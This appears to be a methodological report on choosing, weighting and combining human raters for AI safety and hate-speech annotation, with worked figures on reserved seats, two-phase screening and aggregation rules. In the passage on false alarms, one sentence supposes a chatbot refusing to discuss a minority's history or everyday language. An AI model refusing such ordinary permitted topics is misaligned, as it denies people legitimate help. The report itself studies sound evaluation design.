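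Larger comparisons confirm that there is no general rule. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) used about 136,000 ratings that 8,472 people gave to social media posts to compare how members and non-members of 29 groups judged posts aimed at those groups. Their judgements differed significantly for 16 groups, with members flagging more in ten cases and less in six. The most sensitive raters may also come from a different group. Transgender women, for example, were especially likely to flag posts aimed at gay, lesbian and bisexual people. A developer who only matches raters to the targeted group would miss this, but a pilot like the one Parrish and colleagues simulated could reveal it.

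In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), outsiders flagged more than members of the targeted group did. Three members and three outsiders rated each of 6,822 posts, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of them. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings to posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, and lower ratings to posts about Asian people. A developer who wanted only the most flags would have to choose outsiders for three of these four groups.

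The wording of the question may explain part of this result. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the target group, so outsiders had to guess how other people would feel. In DIVE, raters in all groups gave higher scores when they estimated harm to others than when they reported harm to themselves. Outsiders may therefore overestimate the harm.

### More flags and better flags

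One rater may flag more harmful items than another because they are better at telling harmful from harmless items, or because they have a lower threshold for flagging any item. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) separates these two reasons with signal detection theory. In this model, each item gives the rater an impression of harm, which is stronger on average for harmful items but varies by chance. The rater flags the item if the impression exceeds their personal threshold.

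Suppose impressions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for harmless items.

| Rater | Average impression of harmful items | Threshold | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |
| Lower threshold | 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Better judgement | 1.5 | 1 | 69% | 16% |

The last two raters catch the same share of harms, so measuring recall alone cannot distinguish them. They differ in how many harmless items they flag, and the gap widens in a panel. If the raters' impressions are independent, five raters with the lower threshold together flag 84% of harmless items, compared with 58% for five raters with better judgement.

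To tell which kind of rater a group supplies, a researcher needs items whose harmfulness is established independently of the raters. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) used items that nearly meet this requirement. In five experiments, Americans read invented comments and flagged those they would normally report. Half of the main comments were plainly abusive, with threats or dehumanising insults, and half were mild criticism. Across the experiments, people were 17% to 63% more likely to flag abuse of their own side than abuse of their opponents.

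These additional flags were correct, since the comments were abusive. Special knowledge cannot explain them, because the wording was the same whichever side a comment attacked. Loyalty is a more likely explanation, and Enock and colleagues treat the pattern as bias. The sides were political parties and camps on vaccination, climate change and abortion, so the result may not apply to ethnic or sexual minorities. It still suggests that a panel without anyone from the attacked side will miss some obvious abuse.

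When there is no independent answer to check against, some researchers ask another person to settle disagreements between raters. *DisaBench* (2026), a test for disability-related harms in language models, has two judgements for each of 525 prompt-response pairs. The two raters disagreed on 143 pairs, and another rater judged 57 of these harmful and 86 safe. If a flag from either rater were enough, the panel would have flagged 210 pairs, of which 124 (59%) were harmful according to the final labels. Requiring both flags would have avoided every false alarm but caught only 54% of the harmful pairs. These figures are only a guide because the final labels rest on one more person's opinion and nobody reconsidered the pairs that both raters had passed.

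Training experiments add little evidence that group members' ratings produce better classifiers. Suvarna and colleagues found that a classifier trained on members' ratings classified 75.2% of test posts correctly, compared with 72.3% for one trained on outsiders' ratings. But they used members' ratings as the correct answers, which favours the first classifier. A classifier trained on the majority vote of members and outsiders together reached 74.9%. Goyal and colleagues used test sets that neither of their groups had labelled, and the results were mixed. On the HateCheck hate speech test set, their classifier trained on LGBTQ ratings ranked a toxic item above a harmless one 79% of the time, compared with 75% for the classifier trained on the control pool's ratings. On ordinary news comments, the figures were 87% and 90%.

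*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) is more recent and easy to mistake for support. It examined HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three people as hate speech, offensive or normal. In the test set, 42.6% of the disputed posts had both "hate speech" and "offensive" labels but no "normal" ones. Models trained in three different ways correctly classified about 80% of the undisputed posts but only 55% to 58% of the disputed ones. The paper recommends that people from the targeted communities judge such content.

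HateXplain has no information about its raters' backgrounds, so the analysis cannot show that these people would judge differently or better. The analysis's main finding also concerns severity, because all three raters saw something wrong with the boundary posts, and any panel that counts "offensive" as a flag would have caught them. The study does offer evidence about thresholds. In 58% of the pairs of raters who gave a boundary post different labels, the words they had marked as the basis for their decisions overlapped by more than half. They had apparently noticed the same thing and differed over how bad it was.

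### Differences within the targeted group

Members of a group often disagree about what harms it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) studied slurs that some members of the insulted group have *reclaimed*, meaning they use them among themselves with affection or pride. Black, LGBTQ and female raters each judged 100 posts containing a slur against their own group. Agreement within the three sets of raters was only 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Each set had just six to nine people, recruited through networks of AI researchers, so the exact values mean little, but they are low enough to rule out treating one member's answer as the group's.

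Raters' experience and attitudes may be better guides to who will find harms than their social group. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people who had seen more online toxicity gave higher harm ratings. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), raters who held more racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive, while those who thought hate speech did serious harm found them more offensive. A developer can use a questionnaire about experience and attitudes to select sensitive raters, but they may not be accurate, so the developer should also check whether they rate harmless items as harmful.

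### False alarms can silence the group itself

For many safety tasks, a false alarm only wastes a reviewer's time. In content moderation, it can remove someone's speech, often that of a member of the group the filter is meant to protect. Chance and colleagues cite earlier work in which automatic filters flagged reclaimed slurs and disproportionately took down posts by Black and transgender users. In their own data, scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, generally matched the raters' judgements better when the raters assumed the author was an outsider. A chatbot trained on too many false alarms could refuse to discuss a minority's history or to repeat its everyday language.

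This objection is a reason not to treat one flag as a verdict, but it isn't a reason to prefer outsiders. If members' own judgement is the standard, outsiders raised more false alarms than members did about several groups in *ModelCitizens*. The developer can keep the one-flag rule for finding items and use a second stage to decide what to do with them. In *STAR*, when two raters' scores differed widely, a third rater, also from the group under attack, read both explanations before deciding. Such a review can remove false alarms but can't recover a harm that the first panel missed, so it makes sense to make the first stage sensitive and leave accuracy to the second.

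The developer should also include harmless items in any pilot, particularly the group's own jokes, slang and accounts of discrimination. Choosing the group that flags most often, as in the simulated pilot, favors groups with a low threshold for flagging. It would be better to set a limit on false alarms and choose the group that catches the most harms while staying below it.

### The burden on raters

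Targeted panels make the people under attack read more of the abuse. Suppose a pool of 1,000 raters contains 50 members of group C, and 1,000 items attack C. With five random raters per item, each member of C sees five of these items on average. If at least three of the five raters for each item must come from C, that average rises to at least 60.

Muhumuza and colleagues, who recommend such raters, acknowledge that repeated exposure to slurs and threats does psychological harm. They call for appropriate pay, voluntary participation with clear warnings, mental-health support, and care about who speaks for a community. Voluntary participation matters in practice, since 13 of the 54 people who answered the screening survey for Chance and colleagues declined before the rating began, and only 21 finished.

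Some projects already limit raters' exposure to harmful content. Goyal and colleagues capped comments that a classifier flagged as likely toxic at 30% of the total. Rastogi and colleagues showed raters the prompt first and revealed the image only if they chose to see it. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, reports that one of its two suppliers requires raters to opt in to sensitive content and lets them withdraw at any time without consequences, while the other limits screen time and rotates tasks. These measures seem sensible, but the projects do not report whether they prevented harm.

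The detection formula uses a product, so the order of raters does not change the chance of catching a harm. The developer can therefore also reduce exposure by showing each item to two outsiders first and passing it to members of C only if neither flags it. If 80% of outsiders would flag a blatant threat, only 4% of such threats reach C, whose members then spend their time on the subtle items that outsiders miss. Stopping at the first flag reduces exposure further, since an item that half of C would flag takes an average of 1.75 ratings from a group of three instead of all three. Because the developer no longer learns how many people would have flagged the item, this method suits a search for harms but not an estimate of opinion. Members of C should still review flagged posts that use the group's own language before anyone removes them, since outsiders are most likely to misjudge these posts.

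## One design for a representative estimate and for harm detection

A developer often wants to use one budget both to estimate how much of the population would flag a chatbot's answers and to find harmful answers, including those only a small group would notice. In the three-group example, how much these aims conflict depends on how many members of group C rate each item.

### The price of reserved seats

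Suppose five people rate each item. The developer reserves some seats for members of C and fills the rest at random from the whole population. To estimate the average flag rate over many items, the developer weights the ratings so that C again counts for 5%. The last column assumes that members of C flag 5% of harmless items and everyone else flags 2%.

| Seats reserved for C | Chance of catching the example item | Kish's design effect | Effective size of 1,000 ratings | Chance of flagging a harmless item |
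|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 1.00 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 74% | 1.20 | 835 | 13% |
| 2 | 85% | 1.59 | 629 | 15% |
| 3 | 91% | 2.38 | 420 | 18% |
| 4 | 95% | 4.75 | 210 | 20% |

With one reserved seat, the member of C misses the item with probability 0.5, and each of the four random raters misses it with probability 0.85. The chance that at least one of the five raters catches it is therefore 1 − 0.5 × 0.85⁴, or 74%. On average, C supplies 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2 of the five ratings, or 24%, and everyone else supplies 76%. Kish's design effect is 0.05² ÷ 0.24 + 0.95² ÷ 0.76 = 1.20.

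The first reserved seat raises the chance of detecting harm by 18 percentage points and reduces the effective sample by about a sixth. The fourth adds less than 4 points and halves the remaining effective sample, because it replaces one of the last two random raters. For this item, the stratified formula gives a smaller loss, with a design effect of 1.04 for one reserved seat and 2.04 for three.

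Reserving seats also increases false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 items contain the harm, going from no reserved seats to three raises catches from 28 to 45 and false alarms from 98 to 170. The share of flagged items that are truly harmful hardly changes (22% and 21%), so the main drawback is that reviewers have 216 items to check instead of 126. The number of false alarms depends heavily on how often C flags harmless items. If C flagged 10% of them instead of 5%, three reserved seats would produce about 290 false alarms.

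Parrish and colleagues reserved three of five seats in their simulation. They advise against giving all the seats to one group, partly because without ratings from other groups, the developer couldn't check whether any of them had become more sensitive to that type of harm.

### Separate samples for the two aims

The reserved ratings barely improve the population estimate. If three of the five seats are reserved, discarding those ratings leaves two random raters and a design effect of 2.50. Keeping them lowers it only to 2.38. The developer can therefore treat the two kinds of rater as separate samples with little loss of precision, using random raters for the estimate and members of C to search for harm.

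The two samples can then cover different items. The estimate needs items that represent everything the chatbot produces, while members of C can concentrate on items likely to contain a harm they would notice.

A developer that also wants to know how common harmful items are can still sample risky ones more often if it knows each item's chance of selection. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes sorting comments into bins by a classifier's score, having people judge a random sample from each bin, and weighting the results by bin size. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because people make the final judgements.

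*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that Pinterest has used daily for over a year. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views times its risk score plus a small constant. The constant ensures that a risk score of zero doesn't exclude an item from the estimate. Each selected item then gets a weight of one divided by its chance of selection.

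Favouring risky items helps little unless the score identifies them well. Kalton and Anderson (1986), in *Sampling Rare Populations*, calculated the gain for a trait that 5% of a population has. Compared with proportional allocation, Neyman allocation lowers the variance of the estimated share by 4% if a stratum with a fifth of the population contains 40% of the cases, and by 32% if it contains 80% of them.

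### A mixed pass followed by a targeted one

The developer can also collect ratings in two phases. In a *mixed pass*, randomly chosen raters judge every item and say whether it concerns group C. In a *targeted pass*, members of C then judge the items that seem relevant to their group. Medical surveys use the same structure, with a cheap questionnaire for everyone followed by an expensive examination for those who may have a disease.

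Kalton and Anderson report two rules of thumb from the statistician W. Edwards Deming for when screening before a second phase is worthwhile. The first is that the second phase should cost at least six times as much per case as the screening, and preferably 40 times. The second is that the screening should miss few cases. If 5% of all items are harmful, fewer than about 1.25% of the items held back from the second phase should be harmful. Two human panels clearly fail the cost rule, since three members of C cost about as much as four random raters. But the developer needs the random raters for the population estimate anyway, so using their answers for screening costs almost nothing extra.

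Missed cases are a greater danger than false positives in the first phase, so Kalton and Anderson recommend loose criteria there. In one hearing survey they cite, the threshold for deafness was lower at home than in the laboratory. When screening items for rating, one person's answer that an item concerns C should be enough to send it to the second phase.

A language model is a cheaper screener, but the evidence for it is weak so far. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, divided countries into four groups by their survey answers about values. They looked for items that most people in exactly one group would probably consider unsafe, and trained two small models to distinguish these from items that all the groups considered safe. The better model had an F1 score of 0.72. Half the items were of each kind, so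 a program that flagged every item would have scored about 0.67.

The developer must also send some of the items held back to the targeted pass to learn what the screening missed. The Australian survey behind *Psychosis prevalence and physical, metabolic and cognitive co-morbidity* interviewed 1,825 people who had screened positive and 164 who had screened negative. The Greek school survey used in *Epidemiology of Alcohol Use in Late Adolescence in Greece* selected everyone with a high screening score, 30% of those with a middle score and 10% of those with a low score.

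Items in the targeted pass are not a random sample, so their ratings need weights. The weight of an item is

1 ÷ (chance of entering the mixed pass × chance of being sent on).

*Improving Survey Inference in Two-phase Designs Using Bayesian Machine Learning* (2023) describes the usual further correction for nonresponse, which is to divide by the response rate in each category. This matters here because members of C may decline to read the most abusive items. If the raters are unbalanced, the developer also multiplies by the post-stratification weight of each rater's group.

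Suppose a random sample of 1,000 items goes through the mixed pass. The developer sends on all 200 that seem to concern C and a random 80 of the other 800. Each of the 200 items has a weight of 1, and each of the 80 has a weight of 10. If members of C flag the 200 items 14% of the time and the 80 items 5.6% of the time, a plain average gives C a flag rate of 11.6%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 5.6%, or 7.3%.

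The population estimate is simpler to calculate. Every item received random raters in the mixed pass, so the developer can use those ratings alone.

### How combining ratings can undo the allocation

A developer can lose the benefit of reserved seats when it combines the ratings. With three reserved seats, a member of C has a weight of 0.05 ÷ 0.62, or 0.08, and anyone else has a weight of 0.95 ÷ 0.38, or 2.5. If all three members of C flag an item and two people from other groups pass it, the weighted mean is 0.24 ÷ 5.24, or less than 5%. This correctly limits C's influence on a population estimate, but in a test for harm it hides the fact that every rater from C flagged the item. An unweighted majority vote would flag the item, but one or two reserved raters could not form a majority by themselves.

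The table compares five rules for the same panel, again with three members of C and two random raters. The harmful item is the one from the three-group example.

| Rule for flagging an item | Harmful item flagged | Harmless item flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any rater flags it | 91% | 18% |
| At least half of C's three raters, or of the other two, flag it (worst-group score) | 64% | 5% |
| At least two of C's three raters flag it | 50% | 0.7% |
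| At least three of all five raters flag it | 24% | 0.05% |
| The weighted mean exceeds 50% | 13% | 0.3% |

The weighted mean detects the harm far less often than the any-flag rule would with five random raters (56%), so the developer would have paid for the reserved seats without any benefit.

The rules also differ in who suffers from their errors. Nearly all errors under the majority vote and the weighted mean are missed harms, which fall on members of C. Most errors under the any-flag rule are false alarms, which waste reviewers' time or, if nobody reviews the flags, cause harmless text to be removed. The threshold within C avoids most false alarms, but it ignores a harm that only B notices and overrules members of C who are a minority in their own group. A worst-group score covers every group that has raters on the panel, but it becomes erratic when a group has only one rater, because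 a single flag then puts the group's rate at 100%.

Research projects that recruit diverse raters have run into this problem. Rastogi and colleagues balanced the rater pool in DIVE, but when they measured how many harmful images safety classifiers missed, they used the most common score among all raters as the reference. On average, more than 15 raters gave an image that score, while each ethnic group supplied about six ratings per image. A classifier would therefore rarely have been marked wrong for missing a harm that only one ethnic group noticed.

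Modelling raters separately may not help much if the developer averages the predictions afterwards. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one model with a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged the outputs. On disputed posts, the averaged predictions matched a minority rater's label 31% of the time, compared with 29% for a model trained on majority votes. They suggest that averaging may have hidden minority views that the separate outputs had learned, but they did not test another way of combining the outputs. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) avoids averaging across all raters by predicting which group a text targets and how that group's members would rate it. Its model predicted their combined ratings 22% better than a baseline that did not model individual raters.

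Oesterling and colleagues found that, for most social groups in DICES-350, there were conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Their models describe each group's judgements as a rule that lists reasons to flag a conversation. The researchers suggest adding the reasons specific to smaller groups to the majority's list instead of averaging the groups' rules. This keeps the minority flags, but it can add false alarms and cannot remove any.

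A threshold within each group is reliable only if the group has enough raters. Saakyan and colleagues require at least three ratings from a group and calculate the probability that most of its members would call the item unsafe. With a uniform prior, this probability is 69% if two of three raters flag the item. They count an item as sensitive if the probability that one particular group, and no other, objects is above 50%. By this rule, roughly 10% of items were sensitive in most of the datasets they examined. When they raised the cutoff to 70%, the share fell to about 3%.

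Chance can produce many such items when groups are small. If two groups each supply three raters, and 30% of both groups would flag an item, the rule would still single out one group as objecting 17% of the time. Chance probably played a smaller part in most of the datasets, which had far more than six ratings per item. A developer with three raters per group should collect more ratings after seeing such a result.

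If the developer stores each rating with the rater's group, it can calculate a weighted mean over many items for the population estimate and use a separate, more sensitive rule to raise alerts on single items. It should not report the share of items with alerts as the share that are harmful, because with three reserved seats, the any-flag rule raises alerts on about 21.6% of items when only 5% are harmful.

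Dobi and colleagues use a standard correction for this kind of error. If r is the share of harmful items that get a flag and f is the share of harmless ones that do, then

true share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (r − f).

Here the corrected estimate is (0.216 − 0.179) ÷ (0.910 − 0.179), or about 5%. When harms are rare, a small error in f can change the estimate a lot. If the developer believed that f was 20% instead of 17.9%, the estimate would be about 2%. Dobi and colleagues therefore monitor false alarms at least as closely as missed cases.

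### A plan for $5,500

Suppose a developer has $5,500 to collect ratings from three strata, A, B and C. Each person rates 20 items at $1 per rating, and finding a member of C costs an extra $3.

| Step | Items | Raters | Ratings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed pass, four raters per item | 1,000 drawn at random | 160 from A, 30 from B, 10 from C | 4,000 | $4,000 |
| Targeted pass, three raters per item | 200 that seem to concern C and 80 of the other 800 | 42 more from C | 840 | $966 |
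| Review | About 150 with at least one flag | Reviewers from the groups concerned | | $534 |

If the final raters match these numbers, the developer weights all mixed-pass ratings equally. Otherwise, it post-stratifies them. To estimate C's own flag rate, the developer uses only the targeted pass, giving each of the 200 items a weight of 1 and each of the 80 a weight of 10.

Assume again that 50 of the 1,000 items contain the harm and that 40 of these are among the 200. The plan should catch about 43 of the 50 and raise about 110 false alarms. Reserving two of five seats on every item would catch about as many, but it would take 5,000 ratings and raise about 147 false alarms. It would also leave an effective sample of about 3,100 for the population estimate, compared with 4,000 under this plan (before allowing for people who rate several items). The plan's advantage depends on the screening.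 If only half of the harmful items were among the 200, it would catch about 73% of them, no more than one reserved seat on every item would.

Reviewers should start with the items that at least two of C's three raters flagged. About 22 items would meet this test, and about 20 of those would be harmful. Most of the other flagged items would be false alarms.

The developer should publish the population's flag rate and C's flag rate side by side. Under these assumptions, they would be about 2.8% and 7.3%. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the standard errors are about 0.4 and 2 percentage points. Nearly all the uncertainty about C comes from the 80 sampled items, so a developer who needs a more precise estimate should sample more items first.

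For each alert, the published record should include the number of raters and flags from each group and the rule that triggered the alert. It should also include the number of items that skipped the targeted pass, which is 720 here. On the assumptions above, about nine of those items would be harmful, and the mixed pass would miss about five of the nine.
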